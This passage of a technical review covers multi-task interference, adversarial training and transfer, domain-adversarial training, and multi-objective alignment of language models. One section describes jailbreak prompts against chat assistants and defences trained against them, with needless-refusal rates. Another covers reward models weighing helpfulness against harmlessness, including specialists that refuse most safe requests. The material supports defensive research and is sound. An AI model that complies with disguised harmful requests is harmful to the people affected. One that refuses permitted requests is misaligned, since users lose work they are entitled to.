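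Another negative result comes from Janus-Pro, a full-size model that interprets and generates images. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rao and Rachuri in which seven training strategies and two adjustments after training all changed the amount of conflict, but none improved how well the generated images matched their descriptions.

### Sharing, interference and capacity

Xin and colleagues found that making the network larger was a more reliable way to reduce interference. Computing separate gradients for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With a plain weighted sum, they could train a network four times as deep in a similar time per step, and this improved the whole trade-off curve.

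Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, argue that tasks with separate outputs don't inherently compete at all. A large enough network could contain a separate subnetwork for each task, so any competition must come from a lack of capacity. They tested this on images made of two overlapping pictures, with the task of naming both. Their score for a network is in effect the product of its two accuracies. The table shows how far one shared network fell short of two separate ones:

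| Parameters per network | Two digits | Two items of clothing | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 42,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| 863,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 14.3 million | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The gap almost disappears when the tasks are to recognize two digits, but it remains for a digit and an item of clothing, where the largest network does no better than the next largest. Ruchte and Grabocka suspect that task similarity matters as well as capacity. Training can also fail to reach a good solution even when the network is large enough to represent it, which seems to have happened when Madan and colleagues trained shared networks to recognize both cars and viewing angles.

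Ruchte and Grabocka contrast these tasks with making a classifier both accurate and fair to different groups. Both objectives depend on the same output, so a larger network can't produce a separate answer for each. Where the most accurate answers are not the fairest, there is a true trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

A small calculation shows why useful tasks compete when capacity is short. Take a linear network whose input has two independent features of equal size. Two tasks depend on these features in different proportions, with an angle $\theta$ between their task vectors. Each task has its own head, and its error is 1 if the network ignores the input. With only one hidden unit, the lowest possible total error is

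$$1 - |\cos\theta|$$

With one hidden unit, the error is 0 for identical or opposite tasks, 0.5 for tasks at 60 degrees, and 1 for tasks at right angles. This is twice the diversity constant $\nu$ that Tripuraneni and colleagues' condition gives for the same two tasks. So the same difference between tasks that makes them informative about the features also makes them compete for a single unit. With a second hidden unit, the error is zero at every angle.

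Sharing features between tasks has two advantages when the network has room for it. Suppose two tasks each need 50 features, 30 of which are the same for both, and each feature takes one unit. A network that shares the common features needs 70 units, while two separate circuits need 100. The shared features are also trained on both tasks' examples, so they can form sooner.

A change to a shared feature affects both tasks, so improving it for one can make it worse for the other. Separate circuits avoid this interference, but they use 30 more units, and each must learn the common features from its own task's examples.

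Gradient conflict depends partly on how much the tasks share. *CAMFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, gives a parameter a high conflict score only if several tasks depend on it and their updates to it differ. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) measured conflict in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. The one shared expert had most of the conflict, while the eight specialized experts had almost none. Low conflict can therefore mean either that tasks agree or that they no longer share anything. Separating tasks to remove conflict could also remove the sharing that makes features general.

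### When does conflict lead to richer features?

Conflict between tasks can make a network encode the cue that separates them, as in the two-case example, if the tasks share an output, the input contains the cue, and the network has enough capacity to encode it. The rest of the representation doesn't necessarily become richer, as Flesch and colleagues and Vafidis and colleagues showed with single-output networks. If the network is too small or the cue is missing, as when raters disagree and the input doesn't identify the rater, the network learns a compromise.

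If a network has ample capacity and the tasks have separate outputs or a clear cue for which task to perform, it can instead form separate circuits. Training may then end with every loss at its minimum and no conflict between the tasks, even though each circuit is as narrow as a network trained on one task alone. The argument that more tasks leave fewer solutions doesn't rule this out, because two narrow networks side by side solve both tasks.

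In the example with 50 features per task, a network with fewer than 70 units has to give up some features, and one with 100 or more has room to keep the tasks entirely separate. A network between those sizes can keep every feature, but only by sharing some between tasks. Large networks often share features anyway, as when the transformers trained on seven kinds of geometry question shared a map of cities across tasks. In such networks, sharing has to come from the way training finds solutions, since neither task conflict nor network size requires it.

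## Does adversarial training produce features that transfer?

Adversarial training deliberately creates conflict between objectives, whereas in most multi-task training such conflict is incidental. One procedure alters each input to raise the loss, while training adjusts the network's parameters to lower it. With images, the alterations are usually too small for people to notice. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in a review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that for virtually any image a standard network classifies correctly, some such alteration changes the network's classification.

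Standard training minimizes the average loss over inputs $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss that an alteration $\delta$ can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. Researchers usually measure size either by overall length (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes) or by the largest change to any single pixel value. Each training step has three parts:

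1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, search for the alteration within the limit that raises the loss most.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples, keeping the original labels.

The search starts again at every step, because the worst alteration depends on the current parameters. This makes training several times slower.

Adversarial training changes the data as well as the objective, since the altered images are in effect new training examples. But the extra data can't be its only contribution. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images when the training set was small, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

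### Why accuracy and robustness compete

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with an artificial task. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

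If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, and the average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes and is still right 95% of the time.

In unaltered data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and the weak ones are nearly always right. Under attack they disagree in about 95% of cases, and the strong one is right. Nothing in the input reveals whether an attack has taken place, so a classifier that handles one situation well must fail in the other. If its error on unaltered inputs is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most

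$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,e = 19e$$

| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data doesn't remove this trade-off, because it has the same cause as the one in the two-case example. The trade-off may be weaker for real photographs. People recognize objects accurately and ignore tiny alterations, which suggests that a classifier could too. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

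In this task, adversarial training leaves the classifier using one feature instead of 10,000. So it selects features, and need not make the representation richer. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks still ignored the harder of two useful features. Experiments are needed to test whether the remaining features work better for other tasks.

### Transfer from ImageNet

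Two studies from 2020 tested this on a large scale. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks of four architectures on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and moved them to 12 other image collections. They tested both frozen features and full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy for five of the collections and, from the same results, the average of all 12:

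| Dataset | Frozen, standard | Frozen, adversarial | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With frozen features, adversarial training either helped or made no clear difference on every dataset. More than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. Without them, the averages are 68.0% for standard training and 70.7% for adversarial training. Full fine-tuning shrank the average advantage across all the datasets from five points to less than one. It similarly almost erased the differences between losses in Kornblith and colleagues' experiment.

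The adversarially trained networks transferred better even though they were worse at their original task. When trained against strong attacks, one architecture's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 74% to 57%, but its accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 rose from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks trained against attacks of the same size, though, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10.

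The best limit on attack size varied widely across datasets. Salman and colleagues measured size as the overall length of the change to the image, and the best limits were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. On most of the other ten datasets, limits about ten times smaller worked better. Even a length of 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes each value by only about 0.008.

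Salman and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much fine detail a task requires. A network trained to ignore small changes will also ignore small differences, such as those between two models of aircraft. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have little fine detail to lose. To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 collections to that size and enlarged them again. Accuracy on every dataset then varied with attack size in almost the same way as on CIFAR. They call this evidence supportive but not conclusive.

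The reported gains also depend on choosing the attack size separately for each new dataset. The researchers used different random seeds for choosing the size and measuring the result, so luck doesn't explain the gains. But an engineer who needs one set of features for many unknown tasks would have to fix the attack size in advance, and might lose some of the benefit.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion from 14,400 fine-tuned networks. They started with one standard network and three adversarially trained ones. One of the three was trained on image alterations with an overall length of at most 3, and the other two on alterations that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 or 8/255. They fine-tuned these networks on six datasets, varying the number of layers fine-tuned and the number of images used.

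The network with the limit on overall length beat the standard one on all six datasets, and its lead was larger when there were few images to learn from. Its lead was largest on street-view house numbers and Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet. Fine-tuning one or three blocks of layers worked better than training only the final layer or fine-tuning nine blocks.

The two studies' results are compatible with a moderate attack size being best for CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues found that the smaller of their two per-pixel limits worked better, while Salman and colleagues found that unusually large attacks worked best. These findings can both hold because a change of 4/255 to every pixel value has an overall length of about 6, twice the size that Salman and colleagues found best for CIFAR-10. An attack that is too strong can reverse the benefit. Utrera and colleagues cite a 2020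 study by Shafahi and colleagues in which a network trained with a per-pixel limit of 5 transferred to CIFAR less well than a standard network.

### Do robust features resemble human perception?

A popular explanation for these gains is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore what people ignore, so it learns features closer to the ones people use. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this. In a standard network, the pixels that most affect the loss look like random noise, but in an adversarially trained one they follow edges and other visible parts of the object. When the researchers altered images far more than in training to fool adversarially trained networks, the results often looked to people like members of the wrong class.

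Utrera and colleagues tested how well networks recognize shape, using a version of ImageNet with altered textures. Their adversarially trained network scored 20% without further training, while the standard one scored 11%. After fine-tuning, the scores were 64% and 36%.

Greater reliance on shape can't fully explain the better transfer. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with altered textures, which forces them to use shape, and these transferred less well than adversarially trained networks on every dataset compared. Training against larger attacks makes transfer worse on most datasets. The loss of fine detail explains this better than resemblance to human perception does, since people would ignore alterations of either size.

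Salman and colleagues leave open why transfer improves, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat the resemblance to human intuition as unconfirmed. The pictures are good evidence that adversarial training changes the features, but weaker evidence that the features help on a new task because they are human-like.

### Robustness in newer vision models

Those experiments used convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs. Many newer systems connect a language model to the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers now often test whether an encoder's robustness carries over when they move it to a new system. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder into LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of LLaVA.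 It then measures the quality of captions and answers under attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses a similar replacement. Better scores in these tests would show that the encoder stays robust in a new system, but not that its features suit new tasks better.

An encoder's weaknesses can carry over. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared encoders trained with and without labels, and found that those most vulnerable on ImageNet tended to be most vulnerable when used with a new linear classifier. One type of attack lowered the performance of the encoder MoCoV3 by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% in the new setting.

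*Double Visual Defense* (2025) bears more directly on whether a second objective helps. It trained CLIP adversarially from the start on a very large collection of web images and added a captioning objective. In early experiments, captioning improved both robustness and performance on ordinary images. The two objectives are compatible, since a good caption draws on the same content as a good match between image and text.

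More general features can also create a shared weakness. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that input alterations designed to fool an adversarially trained network fool other networks more often than those designed to fool a standard network. The effect was strongest when the other network was also adversarially trained. The paper suggests that adversarial training leads different networks to learn the same meaningful features, so an attack on those features works on all of them. If so, similarity between networks can be a sign of both general features and a security problem.

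### Can extra tasks replace adversarial training?

If conflict between objectives produced robust features by itself, ordinary multi-task training should make networks harder to attack. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it does. For a small alteration, the most that an attacker can raise the loss is roughly the size of the alteration times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. When the loss is the average over $M$ tasks, the tasks' gradients partly cancel out. If they have equal average size and an average correlation of $\rho$, the network's vulnerability compared with that of a single task is

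$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

Vulnerability falls to half its single-task level with four unrelated tasks, and to a tenth with a hundred. If the correlation is 0.5, a hundred tasks reduce it only to 0.71 of the single-task level.

Disagreement between tasks helps directly in this formula, unlike in the theorems about learning features. Two tasks with exactly opposite input gradients would reduce the vulnerability to zero. But this only means that an attacker can't raise the average loss. Altering the input could still make one task much worse while making the other better. The formula also doesn't imply that a single task is safer when attacked on its own, because that task's gradient need not shrink.

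Mao and colleagues therefore tested attacks on single tasks as well. They used 11 tasks on photographs of indoor scenes, such as estimating depth, finding edges and dividing an image into objects. They trained models on each main task together with each of the other ten, making 110 combinations. Adding the second task made models more robust to attacks on the main task in 90 combinations, and the average improvement in robustness over all 110 was about 10%. Performance on unaltered images improved in 70.

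On street scenes, the benefit of extra tasks was small compared with the damage from attacks. The main task was to divide each scene into regions such as road and pavement, scored out of 100 by how well they matched the true regions. The most damaging attack cut the single-task network's score from 48.6 to 5.0. Extra tasks raised the score under attack to 6.2. Adversarial training on the main task alone raised it to 17.1 but lowered the score on unaltered images to 42.0. The best combination of adversarial training and extra tasks scored 19.5 under attack.

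Two years later, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues retested the claim in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, using 935 networks on the same 11 indoor tasks. They confirmed it for attacks that limit the overall size of the change to an image. But it didn't hold reliably for attacks that could change each pixel by more than 4/255, the limit in most of Mao and colleagues' tests. When an attack targeted one task, 80% of the larger multi-task networks were more vulnerable than the matching single-task networks.

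Ghamizi and colleagues argue that a network's vulnerability to attack depends more on how vulnerable each task is than on how many tasks there are. They prove an upper limit on how much an added task can raise the network's vulnerability to an attack on all its tasks. When tasks are weighted equally, this limit depends on the new task's input gradient and the largest gradient among the existing tasks, but not on the number of tasks. In their experiments, the task of dividing an image into objects raised overall vulnerability most.

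They also found that the apparent benefit of tuning the tasks' weights disappeared under better attacks. The table shows how much the error in depth estimation grew under attack, as a multiple of the original error:

| Training | Standard attack | Stronger, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | 5.6 | 23.9 |
| Depth and objects, equal weights | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| Depth and objects, tuned weights | 1.3 | 18.3 |

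The tuned network looked more than four times as robust until the researchers used a stronger attack, which adjusts its steps as it goes. The weights had made the network's weak points harder for the standard attack to find but hadn't removed them. The second task still helped somewhat under the stronger attack. For edge detection, however, adding the same second task made the network more vulnerable to that attack than training on edge detection alone.

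Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that choosing the right extra tasks can improve robustness, but that adding tasks blindly gives a false sense of robustness. Their results agree with those of Mao and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. Extra tasks can help against weak attacks, but the benefit depends on the tasks and is modest compared with that of training directly on attacks.

### An encoder that hides where its input came from

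Domain-adversarial training puts the conflict inside the network. It addresses a common problem in which engineers have labelled examples from one source, such as film reviews, but need a classifier for another, such as book reviews, where they have no labels. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call these the source and target domains. Their encoder feeds both a label classifier and a domain classifier, which predicts the domain an input came from. Training uses the quantity

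$$E = L_{label}(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{domain}(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

where $\theta_f$ denotes the parameters of the encoder, $\theta_y$ those of the label classifier and $\theta_d$ those of the domain classifier. The label loss covers only the source domain, and the domain loss covers both. Training adjusts the encoder and label classifier to lower $E$, and the domain classifier to raise it. The domain classifier thus gets better at telling the domains apart, while the encoder learns to make this impossible and still supply what the label classifier needs. In practice, a special layer reverses the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

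Domain-adversarial training aims for a representation that has the same distribution in the source and target domains. Ganin and colleagues tested it on a source of labelled points forming two interlocking crescents, and a target of the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. A standard network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the domain-adversarial network classified every point in both domains correctly. The method also improved on the best earlier results for judging whether product reviews were positive.

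But invariance can destroy information that the labels depend on. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −0.5 and 0 below it. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1.5 and 0 above it. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input correctly in both domains.

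Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But −0.2 and 1.8 both become 0.8, and their correct labels are 1 and 0. The labels conflict in this way at every point, so any prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The label classifier's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and if it learns the source perfectly, it gets every target example wrong.

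The original inputs revealed which domain they came from, and this information resolved the conflict between labels. The domain objective rewarded the encoder for removing this information, which created a trade-off between two tasks that had been compatible.

In this counterexample, half the labels are 1 in each domain. Zhao and colleagues prove that different label frequencies cause a separate, unavoidable problem. Suppose the correct label is 1 for 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in both domains, the label classifier must predict 1 at the same rate $q$ in both. The source error is then at least $|q-0.5|$ and the target error at least $|q-0.9|$, so they sum to at least 40%. A classifier with no source errors has $q = 0.5$ and must therefore misclassify at least 40% of target examples.

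Zhao and colleagues' theorem also covers imperfect invariance. If $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the two errors, then

$$e_S + e_T \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(d_{labels} - d_{features}\right)^2$$

provided that $d_{labels}$ is at least as large as $d_{features}$. These are the Jensen-Shannon distances between the two domains' label frequencies and between their representations. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the example above, with perfect invariance, the theorem guarantees a total error of only about 7%, so it is much looser than the direct calculation. It still shows that reducing the distance between representations eventually raises the minimum error when label frequencies differ.

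Zhao and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they transferred digit classifiers between three datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, even though source training accuracy kept rising.

One remedy is to require less invariance. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, try to make representations match between domains only for examples with the same label. In the example, this would let "yes" be more common in the target. Their method estimates how the label frequencies differ and reweights the source examples to compensate. This improved existing methods, and the gains were large when the label frequencies were very different.

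### Adversarial training of language models

An attack on a chat assistant is usually a prompt that disguises a harmful request or adds text to it so that the model complies. The practical question is whether training against some kinds of attack protects a model against others. This is separate from whether the model's good behaviour would survive later harmful training.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) offers an unusually direct comparison. This defence selects and rescales some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The researchers trained it on one family of harmful examples at a time and on all three together, with the other training settings unchanged:

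| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests accepted | Needless refusals on a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Hand-written attacks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Automatically optimized attacks | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests, without disguises, gave almost the same protection as training on all three attack families. The behaviour carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but neither variety among the training attacks nor adversarial training caused this, since plain requests contain no attack. A likely explanation is that the model already represented harmfulness in a form that survives most disguises, and the defence only had to connect that representation to refusal. A less capable model, or an attack that hides the harm better, might need more varied training.

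Developers can also train on a model's internal activity. In principle, the inner step of the min-max formula could alter that activity instead of the input. GRACE, a method in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025), instead combines a preference loss that favours safe answers over unsafe ones with two objectives for the internal representation. One moves the representations of safe and unsafe behaviour apart, and the other moves those of different kinds of attack closer together. The paper reports that GRACE reduced the success rate of attacks absent from training, including some structured differently from the training attacks, by 35–39%.

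That is a real improvement on unfamiliar attacks, and it came from using several objectives together. But the objectives are compatible, because a representation that separates safe from unsafe behaviour also makes the safe answer easier to choose. Like Sheppard and colleagues' results with a compression objective, this is better evidence that well-chosen objectives help than that conflict between them does.

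## What happens when a model is trained on several human preferences at once?

When someone asks a chat assistant for something dangerous, the most helpful answer and the most harmless one are usually opposites. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the two preferences share one output, as the tasks did in the two-case example. The request usually shows which preference should take priority, so the conflict could push a network to form a useful representation of what makes a request dangerous.

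Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models to see what happens. They used HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 161,000 comparisons with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Starting from each of six language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness part, one on the harmlessness part and one on both, and repeated this with three random seeds. They then measured how often each reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score:

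| Task | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse unsafe requests | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answer safe requests that sound unsafe | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Refuse dangerous requests (another test) | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Pick the better of two ordinary answers | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Reject a good answer to a similar but different question | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

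Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other, because models trained on both often did worse than the better specialist. Most of the loss was in harmlessness. On average, the mixed models scored about 61% on the harmlessness tasks and the harmlessness specialists 71%. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored about 50% and the helpfulness specialists 51%.

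But the first two rows of the table show that the specialists got their high scores even though their preferences were nearly the same for safe and unsafe requests. The harmlessness specialists preferred a refusal for 99% of the unsafe requests and 94% of the safe ones. The helpfulness specialists preferred an answer for 88% of the unsafe requests and 91% of the safe ones. Only the mixed models had very different preferences for the two kinds of request, preferring a refusal for 86% of the unsafe ones and 36% of the safe ones. If safe and unsafe requests are weighted equally, the mixed models were right 75% of the time and the specialists barely more than half.

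This is some evidence for the hypothesis, since the models that had to satisfy both preferences were the ones that learned to tell the requests apart, but it doesn't show that conflict was the cause. The mixed models also trained on more comparisons and a wider range of requests, and a specialist trained on few requests of one kind gets little training signal for learning the difference.

In SmolLM2, one of the two model families, the gap between mixed models and specialists shrank as the models grew. On new comparisons of the kinds they had trained on, the mixed models trailed by about 6 points with 135 million parameters, 4 points with 360 million and 1 point with 1.7 billion. The largest also refused 98% of the unsafe requests in the table's first row, compared with 70% for the smallest, and was no worse at answering the safe ones. This looks more like a shortage of capacity than a true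 trade-off between preferences. But the GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and all the models are tiny by current standards.

Tanwar and Atanasova also report "retention", the share of comparisons the mixed model gets right among those that at least one specialist gets right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, which they interpret as a failure to preserve what the specialists learned. But when two specialists disagree about which of two answers is better, one of them must be right. If they nearly always disagree, nearly every comparison counts, and retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy on all comparisons. For offensive requests, retention was 87.2% and accuracy was 87.0%.

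In the last row of the table, harmlessness training seems to help with a quite different skill, rejecting answers that look good but don't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that this training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers, but a reversed preference would also explain the result. The helpfulness specialists scored far below the 50% expected by chance, so they tended to prefer the misleading answers, and a model with the opposite preference would avoid them. The harmlessness specialists also chose the worse of two ordinary answers 82% of the time. Better understanding of instructions should have helped on both tasks, whereas a preference for whichever answer looks less helpful would lead to success on the trick questions and failure on the ordinary ones.

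### Do the two preferences compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the cause of the interference inside the networks. They called a neuron important to a preference if it was among the most active 10% when the matching specialist read that preference's data. About 50% of the neurons important to either preference were important to both. For neurons drawn at random from the same layers in the same proportions, the overlap was 30%.

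They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons important to only one preference lowered scores by at most 1.2 points on either type of task.

The shared neurons clearly matter, but the reason may have nothing to do with the preferences. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the other two, so switching it off removes more of the network. Some of the overlap may also have existed before preference training. All the reward models started from pretrained language models, and a neuron that is very active on any text would count as important to both preferences.

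To find out whether the shared neurons do the same job for both preferences, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activity from each specialist into the mixed model, a technique called activation patching. A task scored +1 if copying from the two specialists changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if the directions were opposite, and 0 if neither had an effect. The table gives the averages:

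| Neurons receiving the copied activity | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Important to one preference only | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with one preference only | 0.00 | +0.02 |

On harmlessness tasks, the two specialists' activity in the shared neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, there was almost no effect. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the preferences conflict in the shared neurons, and that the networks aren't reusing a common representation there.

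Those two possibilities can both be true. A neuron that detects refusals would be useful to both specialists, even though one rewards refusals and the other penalizes them. Copying its activity from the two specialists could then move the mixed model in opposite directions, although both preferences depend on the same feature. The same applies to a rule and its exact reverse. A better test would compare which inputs activate each shared neuron in the two specialists.

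A similar problem affects Tanwar and Atanasova's claim that each specialist's important neurons suppress the opposite preference. When they switched off the harmlessness specialists' important neurons, correct refusals of unsafe requests fell from 99% to 71%, and correct answers to safe ones rose from 6% to 33%. General damage to the scores would also move both figures towards 50%, and the scores did shrink towards zero.

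### When the total rises and one reward falls

When reinforcement learning trains a policy on several rewards, some can improve while another falls well below its earlier peak. Lu and Jiang (2026) study this problem, which they call cross-objective interference, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*.

Lu and Jiang tested nine established methods for handling several objectives. Five combine the rewards, and four combine the gradients. In the main experiment, a model solves maths problems and can earn three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The accuracy reward requires a correct final answer, the clarity reward requires a final answer in a box and steps that are set out, and the conciseness reward requires a response shorter than the average training response so far. Almost all of their rewards are simple rules like these, which avoid the errors of learned reward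 models but are only rough substitutes for human preferences.

The table shows how a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ended up after training on different rewards. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 34.9 points | 1,020 |
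| Conciseness only | 0% | 15.3 points | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 113 |

With all three rewards, accuracy rose from 2% to about 50% and then fell as the responses got shorter. It fell much less when the model was trained on accuracy alone, so the instability of reinforcement learning explains only part of the drop. The same rise and fall occurred with eight of the nine methods, and the ninth never learned the task.

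The newer Qwen3-1.7B behaved differently under the same training. Seven of the nine methods improved all three rewards together, and only the plain weighted sum led to interference. Size doesn't explain the difference between the two models. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B. The same rewards can therefore interfere much more in one model than in another.

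Gradient conflict doesn't explain it either. Lu and Jiang measured the cosines between the rewards' gradients in three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero as training went on, so PCGrad would have had little to correct.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain how a reward can fall without looking at gradients. For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be one of the rewards, and let $s(y)$ be the combined score. Consider an ideal training step that finds new probabilities $q$ by maximizing the average score minus a penalty for change:

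$$\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As in the derivation of DPO, the solution is each answer's current probability multiplied by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescaled. For a small step, this is approximately

$$q(y) \approx p(y)\,\big(1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by $r(y)$ and summing over all answers gives the change in the average reward:

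$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r s] - \mathbb{E}_p[r]\,\mathbb{E}_p[s]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

A reward rises when its covariance with the combined score is positive, meaning that answers with a high combined score also tend to earn that reward, and falls when the covariance is negative.

Suppose that a policy gives two answers with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, but the bad one has a combined score 0.2 higher, perhaps because it is shorter. The covariance is

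$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0) \times (-0.2) = -0.05$$

With a step size of 1, the law predicts that the expected reward will fall from 0.5 to 0.45. The exact result is $1/(1+e^{0.2})$, or about 0.450. After ten such steps, the expected reward is 0.12, even though the combined score rises at every step.

When the combined score is a weighted sum of rewards, with weight $\lambda_j$ on reward $r_j$, the covariance splits into parts:

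$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \lambda_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} \lambda_j \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first term is how much the reward contributes to its own increase. It is zero when all of the policy's answers to a problem receive the same reward, for instance because the problem is so hard that every attempt fails. The other rewards then determine what the policy learns from that problem.

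The law fits some of Lu and Jiang's results. In an instruction-following experiment, they scored helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words, and also rewarded short responses. The covariance between helpfulness and the total was negative for about 42% of prompts. Helpfulness fell slightly, while the share of instructions followed rose by 19 percentage points.

But the law doesn't explain the main result. On the maths problems, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total reward for fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. A negative covariance is unlikely with these rewards. If there were only two, each worth 0 or 1 with equal weight, a correct answer would always score at least 1 and a wrong one at most 1, so the covariance could never be negative. With three, it can be negative only if clarity and conciseness both have a negative covariance with accuracy. Clarity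 seldom does, because both accuracy and clarity require a final answer in a box.

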